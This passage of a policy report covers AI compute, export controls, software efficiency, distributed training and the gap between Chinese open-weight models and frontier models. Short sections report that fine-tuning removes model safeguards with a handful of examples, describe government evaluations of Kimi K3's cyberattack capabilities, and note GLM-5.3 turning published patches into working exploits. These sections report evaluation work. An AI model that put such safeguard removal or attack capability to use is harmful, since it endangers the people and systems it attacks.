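For a company trying to reproduce an existing capability, the threefold estimate is probably too low because it leaves out post-training and most distillation. The sixtyfold estimate depends heavily on a few steep trend lines. Tenfold is a reasonable working figure between them, but it is one researcher's guess.

### How long a 40-fold shortfall lasts

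Suppose a new capability takes 40 times as much training compute as a company can get under export controls. If the company's own compute stays the same, the time it needs to reach that capability is:

Years = log(40) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needed)

| Yearly fall | Years with constant compute | Years if the company's compute doubles annually |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 1.2 |
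| 60-fold | 0.9 | 0.8 |

With constant compute, the wait would be 5.3 years at the low end of Ho's range (twofold) and just over 11 months at the high end (50-fold). A control meant to delay a rival by three years would therefore be adequate at the low end and far too weak at the high end. Extra chips matter most when software improves slowly. Doubling the company's compute each year shortens the wait by more than a year in the first row of the table and by less than two months in the last.

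These figures assume that the company gets new methods as soon as anyone else does. If leading laboratories kept their methods secret for an average of six months, each wait would be six months longer for a company with constant compute. A company that doubled its compute every year would wait only about four or five months longer, because its compute would keep growing during the delay. The company would also need suitable data and skilled engineers, which published research could not fully replace.

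Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give some evidence of how much of the progress spreads. They analysed the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low score of 15%, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold in about two years, which would have been enough to close a 40-fold gap in compute.

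But progress shared across the industry had reduced the compute needed only 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period. Much of the rest came from techniques, data or teacher models that particular companies had. A developer with only the shared improvements would still have needed about five times as much compute to reach the same capability. By the study's estimate, Microsoft used compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within one company, some models used compute more than 40 times as efficiently as others. Access to a fixed capability can therefore spread quickly but unevenly.

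### Wider access while the frontier moves

Supporters of compute controls reply that better software and cheaper hardware also help the developer with the most compute, which can use them to train a better model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) make this argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They accept that these improvements make training cheaper. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

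The access effect is the falling cost of an existing capability, and the performance effect is the greater capability available for the same spending. Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data. On the curve described earlier, the access effect is the shift to the left, and the performance effect is the resulting rise at any given amount of compute.

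In the example with a 40-fold gap and tenfold progress, the follower can train the leader's original model after 1.6 years. By then the leader has the same new software and, even if it has added no compute, still has 40 times as much as the follower. It will probably have added some. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If the leader keeps that pace and the follower's compute stays constant, the gap will have grown to about 530-fold after those 1.6 years. With threefold software progress, the follower takes longer to match the original model, and the gap grows to about 8,900-fold.

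Mertens and colleagues also found that software greatly reduced the compute needed for modest scores, but that the best scores came mainly from larger runs. They estimate that the training compute of the best models in their data grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, far more than any software gain they measured. Scale accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. The GPT-4.5 figure relies on an outside estimate of the model's training compute, which OpenAI has not published.

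A large lead in compute can produce a much smaller lead in performance. In the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted, ten times the compute raises the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer by 0.79. If a follower scores 50%, a leader with 40 times the compute and equally good software should score about 78%. If better software has raised the follower's score to 90%, the leader should score only 97% with the same compute advantage. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Once both developers' models are good enough for a task, the developer with more compute gains little more from its advantage on that task. It may still keep its customers, for example because it has already built its model into products they use.

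The reply therefore works best when the goal is to stay ahead of a competitor. In trading or litigation, a small advantage can decide who wins, even if both sides' models improve every year. In cybersecurity, a leader may be able to find and fix weaknesses before someone with an older model can exploit them. In such cases, the lead can keep its value even after followers gain every capability the leader once had. Pilz and colleagues also note that leaders increasingly keep their methods to themselves, which would widen the gap further.

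A leader's head start is a poor way to prevent anyone else from obtaining a particular dangerous capability. If a model can help design a biological weapon, a second group that trains an equivalent model is still dangerous, even if the leader now has a much better one. The better model might help develop a treatment, but Pilz and colleagues warn that defence may not keep up in biology. Specialised systems can also need far less compute. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3. For capabilities like these, the head start is useful mainly as time to test models for dangers, warn governments and prepare defences.

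In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) applies the same reasoning to an international agreement that bans training runs above a certain size. He cites software progress of 3- to 60-fold a year. Like a reporting threshold, the limit has to keep falling, so monitoring has to cover ever smaller clusters. Barnett expects enforcement to become infeasible if progress continues until one consumer graphics card is enough to train the models the ban is meant to prevent.

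How soon a single chip could train a model that now needs many depends heavily on how fast software improves. One chip as fast as an H100, running for a year at 40% utilisation, supplies about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. A capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would come within its reach after about six years if software cut the compute needed threefold each year, three years if the cut were tenfold, and less than two if it were 60-fold. These estimates assume the trend continues through an 800-fold reduction for the same capability, and nobody knows whether it would. Barnett concludes that an agreement meant to last more than a few months would probably also need to restrict some AI research, and warns that governments may find such restrictions hard to enforce and verify.

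## Whether better software still depends on large clusters

The forecast that one chip will eventually train a model that now needs thousands assumes that better software helps small developers as much as large ones. It also assumes that researchers can keep inventing better methods without large clusters. If either assumption is wrong, a country short of chips will fall behind in software too. A developer might also avoid building a large cluster by linking several small ones, but whether this works depends on how often the chips need to exchange results.

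### Savings that grow with the size of the run

The 2024 study of 231 language models implied that better methods and data had cut the compute needed to reach a given loss 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* investigates which improvements were responsible. The researchers, most of them at MIT, started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

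| Newer part | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting the parameters, instead of an older one | 1.67-fold |
| A better way of encoding word order | 1.44-fold |
| A different mathematical function inside each layer | 1.17-fold |
| A newer schedule for the size of each adjustment | less than 1.05-fold |

The individual savings were small. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from replacing the older LSTM design with a Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold saving, but the researchers measured only 7.9-fold. They attribute the gap to how well the parts of a modern model work together, which means an old part does more harm there than in the model it came from. Including rough published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenization brings the total to about 76-fold, still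 far short of 22,000.

The researchers then tested whether the savings grow with the size of the run. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, the largest with 20.5 million and 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design:

Loss − 1.9 = A × (training compute)^−α

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no amount of training would remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improves faster as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. With these exponents, the Transformer's advantage more than doubles each time its compute grows tenfold. Replacing four of the Transformer's modern parts with older ones lowered the exponent only slightly, to 0.089, so the modern parts save roughly the same proportion of compute at any scale.

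The other saving that grows with scale came from correcting the 2020 advice to spend most additional compute on larger models rather than more data. Following that advice wastes little compute in small runs but much more in large ones. The researchers calculated this effect from the Chinchilla team's published formula rather than from new experiments.

They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023:

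352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (better division of compute) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The unrounded total is 3,360-fold. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, since log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) is about 0.88. The remaining improvements still cut the required compute by more than half.

The 2023 total is an extrapolation to roughly 100,000 times more compute than the largest models in the experiments, which took on the order of 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller moves the total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. An earlier version of the paper had a much higher total, which Epoch AI's newsletter quoted in early 2026 as more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes remain the largest part of the gain in every variation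 the researchers tried, but this result assumes that their LSTMs were about as good as LSTMs can get. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

The measured rate of software progress also depends on the baseline. If developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without inventing anything new, their software appears to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays two times better than an ordinary Transformer. The improvement over the LSTM grows because larger training runs benefit more from the Transformer. A developer whose compute stopped growing would lose this source of progress, so the waits calculated earlier for a company with constant compute would be too short.

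The effect is most severe for very small developers. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods may have reduced the compute needed by only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips. The effect is weaker for a company such as DeepSeek, whose runs are already large. By the fitted curves, a developer with a fortieth of the leader's compute would still get about a quarter of the leader's saving from the Transformer. The paper is therefore better evidence against the possibility of training a powerful model on one chip than against a large Chinese company catching up.

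It also leaves out most of the recent progress, because the researchers did no experiments on data and stopped at methods from 2023, before reasoning models. Epoch AI points out in its newsletter that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Efficiency gains that appear only as runs get larger can't explain that improvement, though better data probably can.

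### The compute it takes to invent a method

The Transformer saves the most compute in large training runs, but its inventors at Google needed only one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The hardware detail comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which studies 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek's V3, or their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used for all the experiments in the original paper.

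| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP in experiments | Hardware speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Basic design of the model | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1 |
| RMSNorm | Simpler rescaling of numbers between layers | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.2 |
| FlashAttention | Faster calculation of attention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
| ZeRO | Dividing a model's training memory among many chips | negligible | 51 |

About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible on hardware no faster than eight H100s, and about half with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine took almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Engineers can check such a method without training a whole model, though they may need many chips to see whether it works on a large cluster.

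Barnett concludes that limits on compute would not dramatically slow the invention of new methods, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. But compute requirements are rising. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% range 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, which many Chinese companies could still afford but most universities could not.

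These figures leave out a lot of work. A published paper rarely describes the ideas that failed, and researchers often have to retest a method at a larger scale before anyone will risk an expensive run on it. The study also had to exclude the secret methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and did not cover post-training. Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer.

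The other large gain in the MIT analysis took far more compute to find and test. DeepMind's Chinchilla team trained more than 400 models to work out how to divide compute between model size and data. They then tested the result by training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula. That test alone used around 15,000 times as much compute as all the experiments in the Transformer paper.

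Some ideas can't be judged in small runs. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Ideas can also fail at small scale and work at large scale. Training a model the size of GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have achieved nothing, so a laboratory with only small models might have dropped the idea. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully, for example by stopping unpromising experiments sooner. Barnett's data come from a period when the leading laboratories had plenty of compute and little reason to conserve it.

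### What companies spend on experiments

OpenAI's spending, however, suggests that research takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI combined press reports of OpenAI's computing bills with its own estimates of what the company's released models cost to train. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

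Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to publish their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
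| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the training runs. They converted each model's FLOP to chip-hours using an assumed utilisation, then multiplied by a rental price of roughly $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video models, whose cost estimates involve guesswork, and falls to about 12% without them. The table also shows shares of spending rather than FLOP. Experiments account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending because the chips running them tend to sit idle more often.

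Even so, the difference from Barnett's figures is very large. At $2 per H100-hour and only 10% utilisation, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on everything except final runs would supply about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 20 million times the compute in the Transformer paper. A company needs a lot of compute because it tests many ideas, repeats the promising ones at larger scales and checks that they work together. It may also spend more than it needs to because its competitors are spending so much.

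A follower should avoid some of this spending, since it can read papers, study the leader's models or learn that something is possible. In that case, more of its research compute should go to final runs. MiniMax's figures fit that expectation but Z.ai's don't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. A company trying to overtake the leader couldn't take these shortcuts. OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, although GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

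Experiments are also among the easiest things to cut when chips run short. CNAS lists lower research spending as one way companies cope with a shortage, along with stricter limits on customers and higher prices.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems now help invent and test methods, which could weaken the link between software progress and compute. The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

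The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but considered that number very uncertain.

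This is strong evidence that software progress can speed up without a matching increase in how fast training compute grows. It doesn't show that Anthropic could have managed with a fixed number of chips, because its training compute could keep growing at the old rate while AI assistance sped up software progress. METR saw no sign that a lack of compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this because it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

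Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the assessment, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.) The benchmark index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the overall improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

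Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls. On average, those using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if each researcher gained a lot, the company could have gained much less. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues in a personal post that research speed depends on both labour and compute, so making researchers faster speeds up research as a whole by less.

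For example, suppose a project spends half its time on people's work and half waiting for experiments on a fixed number of chips. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast, the speed-up is:

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 12 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8

Experiments now take up 92% of the remaining time. Doubling the chips halves the time experiments take, which makes the project almost 1.9 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times before AI. Cheap research labour can therefore make additional chips more valuable. The AI researchers also need chips, so the company with the most compute can run the most AI researchers as well as the most experiments.

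The opposing argument is that good researchers waste fewer experiments. An AI system might choose tests more carefully, find bugs before a run starts, or learn more from small models, which would also reduce the time spent waiting. If AI systems became good enough at this, software could improve very quickly on the chips a company already had.

Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further. Researchers describe this feedback with a number called the returns to software research, r. Doubling the total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Each round of improvement comes faster than the last if r is above 1, and the process slows down if r is below 1. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1.

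Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's newsletter post, thinks two corrections to these estimates would move r in opposite directions. Software has probably improved faster than the estimates assume, which raises r. But if much of that improvement came from larger training runs, the estimates attribute too much of it to research effort, which lowers r. Ho thought compute would probably prevent runaway progress, but gave about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold software gain in one year. METR's assessment, which came nine months later, makes rapid acceleration look more plausible. But it can't show how AI-run research would go at a company with few chips, because Anthropic had many.

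### Training across several sites

A developer may have enough chips in total but not in one place. In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, and the groups average their corrections after every step to keep the copies identical. The data they exchange each time is about the size of the model.

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, makes these exchanges much rarer. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. It works as follows:

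1. Every site starts with the same model weights.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own share of the data, for several hundred steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference shows where its training was taking the model.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. The software changes the original weights according to the average. It also carries over some of the direction of earlier changes, which keeps one unusual round from throwing the model off course.
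6. Every site copies the resulting weights and starts again.

At two bytes per parameter, an update to a model with 10 billion parameters is 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, and takes 160 seconds to send between sites over a 1-gigabit-per-second link. If each training step takes 10 seconds, how much communication slows training depends almost entirely on how often the sites exchange updates.

| Exchange | Time training | Time sending | Share of time spent sending |
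|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10 seconds | 160 seconds | 94% |
| Every 50 steps | 500 seconds | 160 seconds | 24% |
| Every 500 steps | 5,000 seconds | 160 seconds | 3% |

Averaging among several sites can nearly double the data each one sends, but storing each number in one byte instead of two cancels that out. Engineers can also send one part of the model while the chips continue training, which avoids much of the remaining delay.

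The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so averaging their updates is not quite the same as training together. In the first DiLoCo experiments, on models of at most 400 million parameters, eight groups exchanging results every 500 steps did about as well as ordinary training. Later DeepMind tests on models of up to 10 billion parameters found that the disadvantage shrank as models grew but increased with the number of groups. DiLoCo does not reduce the total FLOP a model needs.

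Prime Intellect used the method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The servers exchanged results every 100 steps, or about every 38 minutes. They ran at 83% of the speed they would have reached with no communication, and at 96% when all were in the United States. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, followed in March 2026. Its developers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet, using machines from participants who could join or leave at any time, and described the run as the largest of its kind.

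| Model | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Three continents | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | Independent sites on the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | One cluster of 2,048 H800s | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 | xAI's data centre in Memphis | about 5 × 10²⁶ (outside estimate) |

Covenant-72B took about a seventh of the compute of DeepSeek-V3 and a thousandth of the estimated compute for Grok 4, which came out eight months earlier. Much of the gap exists because the method has been tried by start-ups and volunteers with few chips, while companies with thousands of chips can afford better links. Google's 2023 report on its first Gemini models describes training the largest one across several data centres with ordinary step-by-step exchanges, because Google's own network between the buildings was fast enough. A frontier run therefore doesn't have to fit in one building,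 but nobody has published one that relied on ordinary internet connections.

Larger models also need better links and larger sites. An update for a model with a trillion parameters would take more than four hours to send at 1 gigabit per second, and a 100-gigabit link would cut that to 160 seconds. In the basic method, each site also has to hold the whole model. Training usually takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the software stores corrections and running averages as well as weights. A trillion parameters would need 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s, before counting intermediate results, so each site would still be a substantial cluster. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett mentions a limit on the total memory of unmonitored clusters as one possible response to distributed training.

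Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because most of the work is generating attempts at tasks. A machine doing that only has to run the model, without exchanging anything with the others while it works. It downloads new weights from time to time and sends back text and scores, which are tiny by comparison. Prime Intellect trained its 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, with contributors around the world generating attempts and a central group of chips updating the weights.

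## Model weights: open releases, distillation and attempts at control

Volunteers could help train INTELLECT-2 because each of their machines held a copy of its weights. Publishing a model's weights lets anyone keep a copy permanently. By 2026 most of the best open-weight models came from Chinese companies that were short of chips, and American companies accused several of these companies of training on the outputs of American models. The US government tried twice to control models directly, but neither attempt restricted published weights.

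### From a leaked file to a Chinese lead

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. In March a Stanford team fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had generated. The examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. The resulting model, Alpaca, did about as well as the OpenAI model in the team's own small test.

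In a memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google researcher reacted to projects like this by arguing that Google had "no moat" and neither did OpenAI, because outsiders were improving free models quickly and cheaply. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, take the memo to mean that nothing fundamental stops one AI laboratory from overtaking another. The memo was right about how fast models would spread, but Alpaca was cheap because other companies had already paid for the expensive parts. Meta had used about 82,000 chip-hours to train the smallest LLaMA, and the answers Alpaca was trained on came from an OpenAI model.

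Meta released its next models openly and led the field until DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Meta's Muse Spark model of April 2026 was closed. An analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, found that almost all of the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese. The exceptions included models from Nvidia and Thinking Machines, an American start-up. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to many companies' models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026.

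That share is measured in tokens, which exaggerates the commercial importance of cheap models. Closed providers took 96% of OpenRouter's model revenue between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

### What the holder of the weights can do

Whoever downloads the weights can run the model on private machines. The developer can't see the questions, raise the price or withdraw the model.

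The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Adjusting every parameter takes a lot of memory, so many people use a shortcut called LoRA. It leaves the original weights W unchanged and trains a small addition:

New weights = W + B × A

If W is an 8,000 by 8,000 table, it holds 64 million numbers. B can be 8,000 by 16 and A 16 by 8,000, so together they hold 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. According to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, adapting a general model this way takes hours on one high-end chip.

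Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. Closed models are also vulnerable if the company sells fine-tuning. Researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples for less than $0.20. OpenAI can at least inspect the examples customers send and close their accounts.

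Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and code, so someone with the weights can't repeat the training or easily build the next model. Gomes also points out that being able to run someone else's model doesn't give a country the capacity to train one. Even running the largest models is hard. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its published file is about 1.56 terabytes, which would almost fill the memory of 20 H100s and leave little room for processing requests. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more chips for serving it. Adjusting all of its weights, at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, would take 45 terabytes, the combined memory of 560 H100s.

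### Military uses that need few chips

A much smaller model is enough for some military work. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT from a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence, and had fine-tuned it on about 100,000 military dialogue records. If each record had 1,000 tokens, the training formula gives:

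6 × 13 billion × 100 million ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

One H100 at 40% utilisation could do that in about five and a half hours. Meta's licence banned military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce the ban against the Chinese army. The researchers did not say whether the army had put ChatBIT into service. A few days after the report, Meta announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

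The Chinese military also buys chips in very small numbers. CSET found 97 AI chips in its public purchasing records for part of 2020, nearly all of them American designs. After the export controls began, an army unit in Wuxi sought three A100s in October 2023 and one H100 the following January, according to tenders found by Reuters. Sellers can find a handful of chips on the resale market, and a system designed to detect large clusters would not detect them.

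Public tenders leave out secret purchases, so they can't show how many chips the military has. Controls on large clusters could still limit the quality of the model the military starts from, but only until someone publishes a better one.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It handles text and images and can take in a million tokens at once. In blind tests by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred it to every leading American model for coding website front ends, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad average of benchmarks, only Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expected K3 to bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since R1, with far fewer resources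 than OpenAI or Anthropic have.

K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, according to Fortune (2026). Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that within three days Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it didn't have enough chips to serve them. Moonshot later published the model's weights, which lets companies with more chips serve it. The weights came under a custom licence with stricter terms than the earlier K2's.

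The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test AI models, examined K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs website code in the Chrome browser. The model earns credit in stages, from crashing V8 to making it run the attacker's own code. The second, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 computers. A successful attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

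| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws through which the model ran its own code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model for cyberattacks in June. The Decoder reports the GLM-5.2 result in the first row. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench as a whole, which also gives credit for the earlier stages. K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven.

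K3 can therefore attack a small, badly defended network by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders and the testers had built in a path to the end. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, so those models would have given ordinary customers less help than they gave the testers. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying either kind of attack.

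K3's third place on a broad index is weak evidence of how far it trailed in this dangerous skill, and Z.ai soon narrowed the gap. In October, researchers at Epoch AI gave Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

### How far open models trailed in autumn 2026

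The broadest measurement comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and calculated how long ago a closed model had first scored higher. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 on 18 November, so by score alone K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. Epoch AI used a looser standard because every score is uncertain. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch AI had simply required a higher score, the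 average lag would have been six months.

Mozilla used METR's data up to 1 September and a different measure, the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a human expert would take. Mozilla estimated that open models reached a given length 4.4 months after closed ones, and that the length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Open models would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued, but a forecast from two fitted curves is risky, and the lag Epoch AI measured had grown slightly. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

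The lag was longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. In July, UK AISI compared earlier models on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures do not show that the lag grew between July and October.

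Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed ones, counting the days from the first closed model to score as high until the open model's release. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* gives 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. These lags are short partly because they are measured at release, when an open model is closest to the frontier. By 3 December, no better open model had followed K3.1 Pro, and its lag had grown to 93 days.

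| Source | Latest data | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Score on many benchmarks, every day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity score | 6 to 7 months |
| HeadTopics, on Raschka | December 2026 | Broad benchmark index | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

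All the general figures probably understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more for the public ones. Leading American companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. The lag is even longer for someone with little hardware. In Mozilla's data, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

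### Does a frontier model still need a large pretraining run?

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that "frontier capability no longer requires massive pre-training spend". He bases this partly on DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost under $6 million, whereas Amodei had predicted $5 billion to $10 billion for frontier runs in 2025 and 2026. But this compares the rental price of one finished run with a forecast for much larger models.

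Grogan also cites GPT-5, which used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 and did better because OpenAI put more work into post-training. But Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times its estimate for GPT-4 and 20 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that a small run is enough.

Models that followed the leaders support Grogan better. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, trained with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and used an estimated 86 times as much compute. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 used the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from post-training. Other companies can also improve a model they download through post-training. For example, the American company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its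 coding agent, Composer 2.

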